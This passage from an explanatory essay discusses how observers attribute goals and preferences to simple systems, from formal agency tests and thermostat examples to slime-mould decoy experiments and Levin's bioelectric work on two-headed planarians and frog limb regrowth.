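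These checks test for consistency. The beliefs don't have to be true, the rewards don't have to exist in the machine or its surroundings, and the machine never observes the rewards. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as acting on the imagined world. So although the method uses facts about the inside of the machine, the observer still supplies the world that the machine's beliefs are about.

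Kenton and colleagues, in *Discovering Agents* (2022), test whether a system would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose somebody replaces a heater with an air conditioner and leaves the thermostat unchanged. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and makes the room colder. The thermostat seems to fail the test, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the effects of its actions.

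But Biehl and Virgo point out that this definition depends on how the system came to exist. An engineer building a thermostat for an air conditioner would have wired the switch the other way round. If we include the engineer's work in the test, the thermostat passes, because its wiring depends on the effects its switching would have. The heater with Ashby's random rewiring passes without an engineer, since it would rewire itself. A falling stone fails either way, because nothing would have changed its path on account of where the path led. This test comes closer than the others to what people mean by acting for a goal, but the observer has to decide how much of a system's history to include.

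### Every behaviour is the best way to do something

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, ask what one can learn from behaviour alone. They study "as-if" agency, which means behaving as an agent with certain goals and beliefs would, and leave open whether a true agent needs anything more. They say that sceptics may be right that thermostats lack something important, but that a theory should still explain in what sense a thermostat behaves like an agent.

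Their framework divides time into steps. At each step the system gives an output, such as "heater on", and receives an input, such as "18 °C". An imagined theorist knows the system's whole policy, meaning how it would respond to any sequence of inputs, including ones that never occur. If the system is partly random, the policy gives the probability of each response.

The theorist then imagines an environment that takes the system's outputs, returns inputs, and at each step produces a signal for success or no success. The system never sees this signal, but the theorist takes its goal to be making success happen at least once. McGregor and colleagues call this environment a "teleo-environment", and it represents both what the system believes about the world and what it is trying to do. If no other policy has a higher chance of success there than the system's own, the theorist may attribute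 those beliefs and that goal to the system. The real environment plays no part in this, so a thermostat in Norway can be a perfect agent for an imagined house in Brazil.

They then show that every system has at least one such reading. In an environment where success never occurs, whatever the system does, every policy has zero chance of success and is therefore as good as any other. A stone therefore counts as perfectly rational in pursuing a goal that it can't affect.

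Requiring an agent's policy to do better than every other policy in some environment would not exclude the stone. McGregor and colleagues prove that all deterministic policies, which include the stone's, meet this stricter requirement and that no others do.

Random policies fail because they can't be the only best policy. A policy that tosses a coin is a mixture of policies that don't, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. If the mixture is as good as possible, every policy in it must be just as good, since a worse one would lower the average. For example, the controller from an earlier section tossed a coin to choose between two identical heaters, but always using the left heater works equally well.

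Given a deterministic policy, we can build an environment in which that policy is the only optimal one. For an ordinary thermostat's policy, the environment gives the system a random temperature reading at each step. If the system has responded as a thermostat would at every step so far, it succeeds at that step with probability 1/2. After one wrong move, it can no longer succeed. A system that always behaves like a thermostat is therefore certain to succeed eventually, while one that makes its first wrong move at the third step has only two chances and succeeds with probability 3/4. Every policy other than the thermostat's risks failure in the same way.

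This construction works as well for a clock as for a thermostat. It also works for a heater that is stuck on, and for a marble in a bowl if we describe its motion in steps. In each case, the goal is to do whatever the system was going to do anyway. The bacterium *E. coli* fails the test because its tumbles are random, so the test detects determinism rather than agency. McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by whether their behaviour is optimal for something.

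It also undermines McCarthy's hope that two very different sets of beliefs would rarely do equally well, at least if optimal behaviour is the only requirement. In another example from the same paper, a system's first step either succeeds and leads to situation X, with probability 0.9, or fails and leads to situation Y. The system can't tell which has happened. At the next step, action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. Since the system needs only one success, it should choose B, which gives it a 100% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 90% for A.

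On one reading, a system that chooses B is certain that it is in Y. This is bad reasoning about the evidence, which makes X nine times as likely, but it leads to the right action. McGregor and colleagues prove that such a reading is always available if the policy was optimal to begin with. In what they call "value-laden filtering", the theorist uses Bayes' rule to update the system's beliefs on what it has seen and on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it has. On another reading, the system believes that it is probably in X but doesn't care what happens there, because a second success is worth nothing. The theorist gets this reading by changing the environment so that success can occur only once, and then ordinary Bayesian updating is enough. Both readings fit everything the system would ever do, so the observer can choose either.

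These results change when a system has limited abilities. For example, a driver must take the second of two exits that look the same, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the wrong exit, and if he never does, he misses both. His best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gets him home one time in four. Every other policy without memory does worse. McGregor and colleagues discuss a version of this problem, a classic in decision theory, and show that here one can't attribute beliefs that update by value-laden filtering.

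They see this as a possible way forward. Their framework determines which goals and beliefs one may attribute to a system, but not which of them are better or more natural, or when the intentional stance is more productive than the physical one. They doubt that anyone would find it helpful to explain a real agent's behavior by saying that it believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect that the missing part involves limited memory and computing power. They also point out that their framework doesn't distinguish beliefs that are true in the same circumstances. A person can believe that a jar contains seven biscuits without believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49, but the framework treats these as one belief.

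Others restrict the goals directly. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, ask how much more likely a policy is to come from an agent pursuing a few rewards than from a less demanding source, such as a random choice of policy. The goal "do exactly what you were going to do" needs a reward or a penalty almost everywhere, so allowing only a few rewards excludes most goals of this kind. Xu and Rivera tested the idea in artificial worlds with ten states. The policies they rated as more goal-directed tended to stay in the same state less often. This may be a poor guide to thermostats, whose purpose is to keep a room's temperature steady.

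### What is left to the observer

Anyone applying any of these tests has to decide where the system ends, what counts as its inputs and outputs, which goals to consider and how to measure simplicity. After that, Orseau and colleagues' method is arithmetic, so two people who make the same decisions and watch the same system will get the same odds, whatever they feel about it.

This is a better answer to Searle than McCarthy could give. Anyone who attributes a mind to a hurricane must now state what the hurricane wants, count the length of that statement, and use it to predict the storm's path as well as a meteorologist can. Deciding to see a mind in the storm doesn't improve the score. Searle could still insist that a good score isn't a belief, but he could no longer complain that observers are free to reach any verdict they like.

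Unlike a choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, though, the preliminary decisions can change the result. One decision about which agents to consider moved the triangle that changed balloons from almost certainly a device to almost certainly an agent. For a stone or a program that plays go, the gap between the two descriptions is so large that most sensible measures will agree. For the thermostat, the gap is small enough that the choice of language matters. In a language with a short word for "keep near", its agent description might shrink from 20 bits to 15, and the odds would become 32 to one for the agent.

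Whether the thermostat counts as an agent depends on the observer's choice of measure, but the observer has much less choice about which goal it would have if it did. "Keep the sensor at 20 °C" and "keep the sensor at 20 °C until the year 2090 and then at 5 °C" both fit everything the thermostat has done so far, but the first is shorter in any ordinary language. The choice of language also doesn't affect what happens when somebody opens a window.

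The choice between length and running time matters for Dennett's Martians. If the measure counts only length, the Martians and the engineers must give the same odds, however fast the Martians can calculate. Orseau and colleagues also mention measures that depend on the observer's computing power. Under such a measure, a Martian who can follow every particle might correctly call a stockbroker a device while a human correctly calls him an agent, which is the outcome Dennett found intolerable.

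## When does a system without a mind have preferences?

A system can pursue a goal without ranking all the other outcomes. A plain thermostat can hold a room near 20 °C for years without its behaviour showing how it ranks 17 °C against 23 °C, because it never has to choose between them.

A preference compares one thing with another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains. With only two outcomes, a comparison adds little to a goal, because the preferred outcome may just be the goal. With three or more, the comparisons can contradict one another, so we can test whether they are consistent. Preferences also usually involve giving up one thing for another. Someone who prefers a warm house to a cool one may still turn the heating down when gas gets expensive, and the price at which she does so shows how much the warmth is worth to her.

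### An economy thermostat

Suppose a thermostat receives the current price of heat, c, and picks the room temperature T that minimises

(20 − T)² + c(T − Tout)

The squared term measures discomfort, which grows quickly as the room moves away from 20 °C. The other term is the heating bill, since a room loses more heat the warmer it is compared with the outside. Warming a cool room slightly reduces discomfort at a rate of 2(20 − T) per degree and adds c per degree to the bill. The best temperature is where these are equal:

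T = 20 − c/2

So the thermostat picks 19 °C when c = 2 and 17 °C when c = 6. The outside temperature drops out, because a colder day adds the same amount to the bill at every indoor temperature. (If it is 18 °C outside and c = 6, the heater just stays off, since it can't cool the room to 17 °C.)

The table gives the totals for a day when it is 0 °C outside. Lower numbers are better.

| Room temperature | Plain thermostat: distance from 20 °C | Economy thermostat, c = 2 | Economy thermostat, c = 6 |
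| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 °C | 4 | 48 | 112 |
| 17 °C | 3 | 43 | 111 |
| 18 °C | 2 | 40 | 112 |
| 19 °C | 1 | 39 | 115 |
| 20 °C | 0 | 40 | 120 |
| 21 °C | 1 | 43 | 127 |

The plain thermostat ranks temperatures only by their distance from the set point, whatever the price. The economy thermostat trades comfort against cost. At 19 °C it would let the temperature drop slightly further only if that saved more than 2 units per degree, and at 17 °C only if it saved more than 6. It ranks combinations of temperature and bill the same way at every price, so its ranking of temperatures alone changes when the price does.

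If the price stayed at 2, nobody watching the room could tell this device from a plain thermostat set to 19 °C. We have to change the price to find out that it makes a trade-off.

### What a ranking has to be like

A ranking is complete if, for any two outcomes A and B, either A is at least as good as B or B is at least as good as A. It is transitive if, whenever A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C.

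There is little evidence that the plain thermostat's preferences are complete, meaning that they rank every pair of temperatures. If its heater is too weak to reach 20 °C, it runs without stopping and warms the room to 17 °C instead of leaving it at 15 °C, which is some reason to say it prefers 17 °C to 15 °C. But it would switch on and off in the same way even if it ranked 23 °C below 10 °C. We could rank temperatures by their distance from 20 °C, but that would be our own assumption. The missing rankings may not matter much, since people's preferences are also incomplete. Someone who knows which of five dishes she wants doesn't need to rank the other four.

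Violations of transitivity are more damaging. Imagine a controller with a heater and an air conditioner that ranks 19 °C above 18 °C, 20 °C above 19 °C, and 18 °C above 20 °C. It warms the room from 18 °C to 20 °C, cools it to 18 °C and starts again, and the householder pays for every cycle. Philosophers call this a money pump, and the idea goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s. The argument assumes that the system will keep paying however much it has already spent, so it does not apply to a controller with a monthly budget. Donald Davidson required transitivity for a different reason. He held that it is part of what "prefers" means, as it is part of what "longer than" means. No formula like the economy thermostat's could describe this controller, because three numbers cannot each be larger than the next in a circle.

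Indifference is harder to keep transitive. A controller that ignores differences of less than half a degree treats 20.0 °C and 20.4 °C as equal, and 20.4 °C and 20.8 °C as equal, but not 20.0 °C and 20.8 °C. Similarly, people are indifferent between cups of coffee that differ by one grain of sugar, but not between cups that differ by many grains.

Even a complete and transitive ranking may not include a rate of exchange between the things it ranks. An incubator's controller might always choose the safer temperature and use price only to break ties. It ranks every combination of safety and cost, but no saving would make it choose a slightly less safe temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* call such a ranking lexicographic and report Gérard Debreu's proof that no standard utility function can represent it.

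In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that numbers can represent a system's preferences if those preferences meet certain conditions. The system's ranking must be complete and transitive over both guaranteed outcomes and gambles. If the system ranks A above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C must rank equal to B. If it prefers one gamble to another, it must still do so after we mix each with the same third gamble in the same proportion. When these conditions hold, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the system always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. We can choose only the zero point and unit of the utility scale.

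The theorem starts from a ranking, so it can't show that a thermostat has one. The ranking must also cover gambles between temperatures, as well as the temperatures themselves. Suppose a thermostat had to choose between a certain 18 °C and a coin toss between 16 °C and 20 °C. If it minimises the average squared distance from 20 °C, it avoids the toss, because the average is 4 for the certain outcome and 8 for the toss. If it minimises the average distance without squaring, it is indifferent, because the average is 2 for both. The two devices rank all temperatures identically and differ only about gambles. An ordinary thermostat never chooses between gambles, so its behaviour can't show which way of scoring temperatures is right for it.

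### Choices without beliefs

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without mentioning mental states. Under this definition, known as revealed preference, one could say that a thermostat has preferences without asking whether it has a mind. Economists have largely not gone so far as to leave mental states out of the definition.

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. Choices reveal preferences only if we know what the chooser believes. A man who drinks poison because he thinks it's water hasn't shown that he prefers poison. Hausman thought that defenders of revealed preference reasonably wanted economics to be testable, but mistook this for a demand to avoid talking about anything unobservable.

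His objection applies to the economy thermostat even if it has no beliefs in the ordinary sense. If p is the price its meter reports and w is the weight it gives to money, then c = wp. If the room stays at 19 °C, we can infer that wp = 2, but the weight could be 1 and the reported price 2, or the weight 1/3 and the reported price 6. Watching the room while the price changes helps only if the meter is accurate. If a faulty meter reports every price as a third of its true value, the thermostat behaves exactly like one that has an accurate meter and gives money a third as much weight.

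An engineer can settle the matter by opening the box and checking the meter. That answers Hausman's objection for this device, but only by giving up the idea that choices alone are enough to identify preferences. *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) defends mentalism, the view that preferences are real states behind behaviour, as electrons are behind what physicists observe, and not just another way of describing behaviour. The economy thermostat has real states of this kind, since it stores both the number 20 and a weight for money, but calling them mental would be a further step.

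### Three meanings of "rational"

A system can be "rational" in the economists' sense, which requires only consistent choices, without thinking. In 2006 the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik distinguished this sense from two others. Biologists call behaviour rational when it maximises fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes. Philosophers and psychologists call a belief or an action rational when it comes from good reasoning.

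Only good reasoning seems to need a mind. A plant can have high fitness without thinking. The economy thermostat has no fitness, because it has no offspring, but it is consistent, and it would remain so if its makers replaced the calculation with a printed list of prices and temperatures.

Consistent choices also don't always improve an animal's fitness. An animal that always chose the less nutritious of two foods would be consistent but would probably starve. Inconsistent choices can also be sensible. *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* (Berg and Gigerenzer, 2006) discusses an example from Kacelnik and his colleagues, in which animals benefit from trying out options that yield less energy in the short term.

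Foraging can even favour circular choices like the air conditioner's. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal which maximises its rate of food gain may violate transitivity, because a food may soon disappear or a better one may return. BioEd Online's *Why irrational choices can be rational* explains that, for some foods and some probabilities, the best policy is to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. The foods on offer are evidence of what will be available next, so eating A when B is around differs slightly in its prospects from eating A when C is around.

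### A slime mould and a decoy

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell and has no neurons. When two foods differ in only one respect, such as concentration, it consistently moves to the better one. *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of research on the species, points out that simply moving toward or away from a stimulus could explain most such choices. In this respect the mould resembles a thermostat.

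In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether a slime mould's choices were transitive and whether they were independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that adding a worse option should not change the preference between the original ones. Bright light damages the mould, so they created a trade-off by offering it foods that differed in both oatmeal concentration and lighting.

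The choices were transitive, since they formed a linear ranking with no circles. National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* gives the numbers for the other test. When the choice was between 3% oatmeal in the dark and 5% oatmeal in bright light, the moulds went to each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is plainly worse than 3% in the dark. Few moulds bothered with it, but about 80% now went to the 3% food and about 20% to the 5% food. The odds between the two original foods had gone from even to four to one, although neither food had changed. (According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, the moulds that shifted were starved ones.)

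A test that used only pairs would have missed this. *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of university lecture notes, explains that an observer must see choices from at least every set of two or three options before treating them as the result of maximising a preference. Three foods make three pairs and one trio, but ten make 45 pairs and 120 trios, so few biologists are likely to test every set.

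It is also uncertain how much more concentrated food must be before the mould will give up the safety of darkness for it. *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, a review by Beekman and Latty (2015), describes a different experiment in which food had to be five times as concentrated before the mould would forage in the light, whereas the tie between 5% and 3% suggests a ratio of less than two. Perhaps the ratio depends on how hungry the mould is or how rich the foods are.

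Hausman's problem arises here too. Beekman and Latty report that the faster a mould decided among three foods, the less likely it was to choose the best. A mould that quickly chooses a poorer food may not have registered the better one properly, so its choice doesn't show that it ranks the poorer food higher.

### What inconsistency shows

People, bees, birds and individual ants also change their choices when somebody adds a decoy. Beekman and Latty reasoned that if neurons were responsible, the decoy should not have affected the slime mould. It did, so an organism doesn't need neurons to be swayed by a decoy. But it doesn't follow that the same process is at work in people and slime moulds.

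*Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* offers a mechanical explanation for the mould's choices. When a vein touches food, more fluid flows through it. The vein then thickens and carries still more fluid, at the expense of other veins. A small early lead can therefore grow into a large one, and a third food may change which vein gets the lead. *Temnothorax* ant colonies choosing a nest have weaker feedback of this kind, and in some situations decoys don't affect them. So a colony can be more consistent than a single ant, even though the ant has a brain.

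Inconsistency is therefore evidence about how a system compares its options, but it doesn't show much about whether the system has a mind. It is also a poor reason to say that the mould has no preferences, unless we are willing to say the same of people. The decoy effect does rule out a simpler theory, that the mould assigns each food a fixed value and goes to the one with the highest.

The slime mould's choices would be consistent if we counted "3% in the dark, with 1% nearby" as a different option from "3% in the dark". But if every change in the menu creates new options, no choices could ever be inconsistent, just as any behaviour fits some goal if we choose the goal afterwards. Counting options this way is reasonable for a forager whose menu predicts what food will turn up next. To do the same for the slime mould, we would need evidence that weak food nearby carries useful information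 for a mould about a forest floor.

### When "prefers" is a strict claim

To say in a strict sense that a system prefers one option to another, we have to define what counts as a different option before looking at its choices. Its choices from pairs and trios of those options must then fit a single ranking. If we say that it trades one good for another, its choices must also shift as the ranking predicts when we change how much of one good it must give up to get the other. We also need evidence, apart from the choices themselves, of what the system registers about the options.

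The economy thermostat meets these conditions. "It prefers 17 °C to 19 °C when c = 6" is true of it but would be false of a plain thermostat set to 20 °C. The slime mould prefers richer food to poorer food when both are in the dark. But "it prefers 3% in the dark to 5% in the light" is true only when certain other foods are available.

None of this requires the system to feel a desire or to like what it gets. Economists once held that people prefer whatever gives them more pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and to construct utility from it, so even a person's utility, in this sense, is not an amount of pleasure.

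The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines preferences as subjective evaluations. Anyone who uses the word that way can deny that the economy thermostat prefers anything and still accept every prediction about what it will do when the price of gas goes up. But even in people, preferring something doesn't always mean liking it. A man with a toothache who goes to the dentist instead of the cinema prefers the dentist, though he may dislike the whole visit.

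## What have biologists found by treating cells and tissues as pursuing goals?

A slime mould pursues food by moving toward it. The biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University thinks that the cells in an embryo or a wound also pursue goals, but ones that concern the body's shape. A salamander that loses part of a leg regrows only the missing part and then stops. Levin thinks the cells are correcting an error, as a thermostat does when a room gets cold. If he is right, biologists who find how the target shape is set could control growth in ways they would otherwise miss.

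*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (Levin 2022) set out a general framework, called TAME, for treating cells and tissues as pursuing goals. Levin and the bioethicist David Resnik restated it in a two-part article, *Mind Everywhere*, and gave their definitions in the second part (Levin and Resnik 2026).

### Agents, goals and intelligence

Levin and Resnik define an agent as a system that can promote its goals. An agent need not be conscious or even alive, and their examples include viruses, computer programs and corporations. They define a goal as an outcome, event or situation that an agent promotes. These definitions are circular, so they need a practical test to give them content. According to Levin and Resnik, a system has a goal whenever tools designed for goals, such as control theory, work well for predicting and controlling it.

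Levin and Resnik presumably mean that the tools would work if a skilled person applied them, since a literal reading would imply that bacteria had no goals until somebody invented control theory. They accept that judgments about agency are fallible and depend on the observer.

On this account, an agent can promote a goal that it never reaches, so a human embryo has the goal of forming a child even if the pregnancy miscarries. The account also allows for impossible goals, such as the alchemist's, which Nagel's theory did not allow for.

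Levin and Resnik follow William James, who defined intelligence as the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. They say it comes in degrees and list 26 features that contribute to it, including learning, planning and morality. An intelligent agent doesn't need all of them, but it must at least have persistence and plasticity. A thermostat has both, but a chunk of granite has neither, so Levin and Resnik deny that all matter is intelligent and say they aren't defending panpsychism.

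Granite is too easy a test, because a granite ball in a bowl would be as persistent and plastic as the marble discussed earlier. Levin and Resnik's account of plasticity also requires that somebody can change the system's goal, which might exclude the ball. This requirement resembles Flint's question about how easily one can give a system a new target.

### From rewiring to argument

Levin arranges systems along an "axis of persuadability" according to which methods work best for changing their behaviour. A mechanical clock is at one end because people can change its behaviour only by altering its parts, which requires detailed knowledge of how they work.

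A thermostat comes next. To change the room's temperature, a person needs to know how to read and reset the set point, but not how the device reaches it. Animals that learn from rewards and punishments are further along. A dog's trainer doesn't need to know how the dog's brain stores the lesson. Human beings are at the far end, and a reasoned argument can change their plans and values.

For Levin, a system belongs at the point on the scale from clocks to humans that gives us the most prediction and control for the least effort and knowledge. Its material doesn't settle where that point is, and neither does whether it evolved or was designed. If we place a thermostat too close to the human end, we attribute hopes and dreams to it without predicting its behavior any better. We end up adjusting parts one by one, when we could have changed a single setting, if we place a system too close to the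 clock end.

This makes some claims about minds testable. An ordinary thermostat behaves the same way however often somebody rewards it, so it doesn't belong in the same place on the axis as a dog. But a single system can belong in several places. A doctor can persuade a patient to drink less water, but persuasion won't make the patient's kidneys remove less of it. So it seems better to place a system on the axis relative to a particular goal.

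Levin and Resnik also compare agents by the size of their goals. An agent's "cognitive light cone" is the span of space and time covered by the largest goal it can pursue. The name comes from physics, where the future light cone of an event contains all the places and times that a signal from it could reach. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* motivates the idea by pointing out that most definitions of intelligence suit a particular kind of animal, which makes it hard to compare an octopus with a dog, let alone with a robot or a piece of living tissue.

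It isn't obvious how to measure the cone. Levin and Resnik describe it as the region in which events can prompt corrective action. On that reading, an ordinary thermostat's cone covers little more than the air at its sensor now. The thermostat described earlier, which learned to heat a house at five because of what its sensor would read at seven, has a cone that extends two hours ahead. But if the size of a goal includes how long the agent pursues it, even an ordinary thermostat's goal outlasts most animals' plans, because its set point has no end date and it may hold a room at 20 °C for thirty years.

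A single cell mostly regulates conditions in and around itself, while a group of cells that rebuilds a leg corrects an error much larger than any of them. Levin explains in electrical terms how cells come to share such a large goal.

### Voltage as a set point for anatomy

Every cell has a voltage across its outer membrane, because pumps and channels in the membrane control which charged atoms, or ions, pass through it. The inside is usually negative. A cell is depolarised when the voltage difference shrinks and hyperpolarised when it grows. Neighbouring cells can connect through gap junctions, small passages that let ions flow directly from one cell to the next. A change in one cell's voltage can therefore affect its neighbours, and a whole tissue can have a lasting pattern of higher and lower voltages.

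All this is ordinary physiology, but Levin hypothesizes that the pattern also works like a set point for anatomy. It specifies, for example, which end of a worm should have a head, and the cells grow and rearrange themselves until the body fits the pattern. If so, changing the pattern should change what the cells build, even if their genes stay the same.

If a voltage pattern is a set point for growth, it must last after whatever produced it has gone, and cells must respond to the difference between the pattern and the body they have so far. An effect on growth isn't enough, since a house's gas supply affects its temperature without being a set point.

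*The Flatworm Macrostomum lignano Is a Powerful Model Organism* reports that in the 1940s and 1950s Marsh and Beams used electrical signals to control which end of a flatworm fragment became the head. Nogi and Levin (2005) suggested that gap junctions might matter because they carry a signal to the wound that the other end of the fragment has a tail, so the wound can safely form a head. Other researchers had already made a similar proposal for *Hydra*, a small freshwater relative of the jellyfish.

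Levin often calls the voltage pattern a memory, a word borrowed from the study of brains. Rorot (2026) argues in *Looking for keys in model organisms* that researchers start such comparisons with "sketches" when they study cognition in organisms with simple nervous systems or none. Sketches are incomplete matches between the organism and what the researchers want it to represent. A sketch may be partly wrong and still guide useful experiments, so a successful experiment doesn't prove that every part of the comparison holds.

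### Worms with two heads

Planarians are flatworms that can regrow a head and a tail from a piece of the middle. In *Long-range Neural and Gap Junction Protein-mediated Cues Control Polarity During Planarian Regeneration*, Oviedo, Morokuma and colleagues (2009) studied what determines which end becomes the head and which the tail. They found that a brief treatment could produce worms that stayed two-headed after being cut again.

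In 2017, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues extended the experiment in *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*. They cut the heads and tails off worms from a single clone of *Dugesia japonica* and put the middle pieces in octanol, which blocks gap junctions. After about three days they moved the pieces to plain spring water, and on day 21 they counted heads. They then cut the worms again, in plain water, octanol, or SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises the cells by blocking one of their ion pumps.

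| Worms they cut | Treatment after cutting | Pieces | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary worms | Octanol, then water | 593 | 25% grew two heads |
| Two-headed worms | Water only | 100 | 100% grew two heads |
| Treated worms that looked normal | Water only | 155 | 23% grew two heads |
| Treated worms that looked normal | Octanol again | 439 | 24.5% grew two heads |
| Treated worms that looked normal | SCH-28080 | 100 | 1% grew two heads |
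| Two-headed worms | SCH-28080 | 102 | 34% grew one head |
| Two-headed worms | The solvent for SCH-28080, without the drug | 102 | 100% grew two heads |

(One of the paper's figure legends gives 573 pieces instead of 593 for the first experiment. Apart from the two-headed worms, 72% of these pieces grew into normal-looking worms and about 3% had no eyes.)

If the set-point reading is right, two-headed worms should regrow two heads when they are cut again after the octanol has gone, and they did. Leftover octanol is unlikely to explain this, because it leaves the worms' tissues within a day and the recutting went on for months. Switching off three genes for gap-junction proteins also produces two-headed worms, which suggests that octanol produces them by blocking gap junctions rather than through some other effect on the cells.

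Still, the persistence of two heads is weaker evidence than it looks. A piece cut from the middle of a two-headed worm had a head on each side, so its tissue may be symmetrical. It might grow a head at each end because of its remaining anatomy, without any separate record of what to build.

The normal-looking worms, which had one head and one tail, are more interesting because this explanation doesn't fit them. Durant and colleagues compared them with untreated worms and found no difference in the genes they checked that are active in heads or tails, or in the distribution of dividing stem cells, though some of these comparisons used only five worms of each kind. Yet up to eight weeks after the first cut, 23% of pieces from these worms grew two heads in plain water. Durant and colleagues report that untreated pieces of the same size never do this. Octanol had therefore changed something that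 didn't show in the worms' appearance or in these tests.

### Did the voltage decide?

Durant and colleagues used a voltage-sensitive dye to find out what had changed. In ordinary worms, the head was depolarised compared with the tail. The treated worms that looked normal had a second depolarised region at the tail, so their tails were electrically more like heads. In the worms that later grew two heads, the difference from paired controls was statistically significant (p = 0.025).

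This fits the set-point reading, but Durant and colleagues concentrated on worms that went on to grow two heads. The treated worms that grew one head are just as important, because if their tails were equally depolarised, the voltage pattern couldn't explain why some worms grew two heads and others grew one. The dye also reached at most about 0.05 mm into the worms, so the pattern might reflect something deeper in the body that actually determines how many heads grow.

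Changing the voltage is a better test than measuring it. When Durant and colleagues hyperpolarised two-headed worms with SCH-28080, 34% grew back with one head, and these stayed one-headed through at least four further rounds of cutting, long after the drug was gone. Those later rounds show that the drug wasn't just suppressing heads. A single round might not have ruled that out, because *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* reports that SCH-28080 can prevent heads from forming at all in ordinary worms.

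The same review describes an experiment in which researchers depolarised worms with a different drug, which opens chloride channels, and the worms grew two heads. Because the two drugs shift the voltage in opposite directions and the number of heads changes accordingly, a shared electrical cause is more likely, although SCH-28080 could still work by some other route.

The nervous system is a rival explanation. The review also reports that drugs acting on serotonin, dopamine and acetylcholine, which carry signals between nerve cells, can produce both headless and two-headed worms. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), including Levin, built a computer model of how a fragment's head and tail ends form, tested its predictions, and concluded that the nervous system helps determine the direction of the body axis. Voltage and nerves could both be involved, since nerve cells also use voltage and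 gap junctions. But if the direction of the worm's nerves is its record of its anatomy, the voltage pattern near its surface may reflect that anatomy more than it controls it.

### A new set point or a missing one?

The treated worms were much less predictable than a thermostat, which brings the room to 15 °C every time someone turns the dial down from 20 °C to 15 °C. A quarter of the worms grew two heads after the first cut. The rest looked normal until the next cut, when about a quarter of them grew two heads. At that rate, out of 100 treated worms, about 75 would still have one head after the first cut, 56 after the second and 42 after the third. Two pieces of the same worm could also turn out differently.

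Durant and colleagues wrote of "editing" the worm's pattern memory, but their model suggests that a normal-looking treated worm has lost its old set point rather than gained a new one that specifies two heads. They supposed that in an ordinary worm a signal travels from head to tail and keeps suppressing a natural tendency toward random results, and that blocking the gap junctions breaks down this signal. Giving worms octanol is then less like turning a thermostat's dial than like hitting the thermostat so that it no longer controls the heater reliably.

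The two-headed worms, by contrast, regrow two heads every time. Durant and colleagues described the electrical state as a bistable switch, meaning that it has two stable positions. A marble on a surface with two hollows is also bistable. A hard enough push rolls it from one hollow into the other, where it stays, but nobody would describe this as editing the marble's memory.

Another experiment with octanol suggests there may be more than two hollows. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that planarians of the species *Girardia dorotocephala*, when decapitated and briefly treated with octanol, sometimes grew heads shaped like those of other species. The brain and the distribution of stem cells changed as well. The worms' genes were still those of *G. dorotocephala*, so the same genome can support several head shapes. Octanol carries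 no information about the other species, so these shapes must already have been available to the cells. A set-point theorist can still say that octanol changed the set point to that of another species.

To test whether the voltage pattern is a set point, experimenters would have to create a mismatch between the pattern and the body. They might graft an extra head onto a worm and keep its voltage pattern normal. If the pattern is a set point, the cells should remove the extra head. If they leave it alone, the pattern may start growth in a particular direction without being a standard the cells keep checking the body against.

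### Eyes and legs in frogs

Levin's group has also grown eyes in abnormal places in tadpoles by changing the voltage of embryonic cells. The experimenters didn't have to arrange the eye's parts. Levin and Resnik contrast this with trying to control every gene and cell involved, and they take the small amount of information needed as a sign that the experimenters were working at the right level.

On the set-point reading, a particular voltage pattern specifies an eye. Any ion channel that produces this pattern should work, whichever ion it lets through, and disrupting the pattern where eyes usually form should prevent a normal eye. A control would have to rule out damage from the procedure, for instance by giving embryos a channel that can't conduct ions. Levin and Resnik also don't mention the success rate, which matters because eyes in 1 embryo out of 100 would show much less control than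 eyes in 90.

Even a high rate wouldn't show that the cells are pursuing an eye as a goal. A basic washing machine runs through a long, complicated sequence after someone presses start, but it doesn't check whether the clothes are clean. The cells might likewise run through an eye-building sequence once voltage has started it. Like the snake's strike in the 1943 paper, the sequence would not be corrected along the way. An experimenter could test for correction by removing part of the growing eye and seeing whether the cells replace it.

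Adult frogs don't normally regrow a lost leg. Levin and his colleagues gave adult *Xenopus laevis* frogs several drugs through a device worn on the stump. Levin and Resnik report that treatment in the first 24 hours was followed by a year and a half of leg regrowth. The drugs can't have directed each stage of that growth.

If the cells have a set point for a leg, growth should stop when the leg reaches its normal size and shape, and what regrows should depend on where the cut was. A frog that has lost only a foot shouldn't grow a second shin. The controls would have to include frogs that wore the device without the drugs, since covering a wound might itself help it heal. Researchers would also have to separate each drug's effects. Because the frogs received a mixture, their recovery doesn't by itself show that a voltage pattern guided the regrowth.

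### Reaching the same body by another route

Levin and Resnik also give evidence that cells can build the usual structure in unusual conditions. This fits James's definition of intelligence more closely than the worm and frog examples, in which cells build something unusual.

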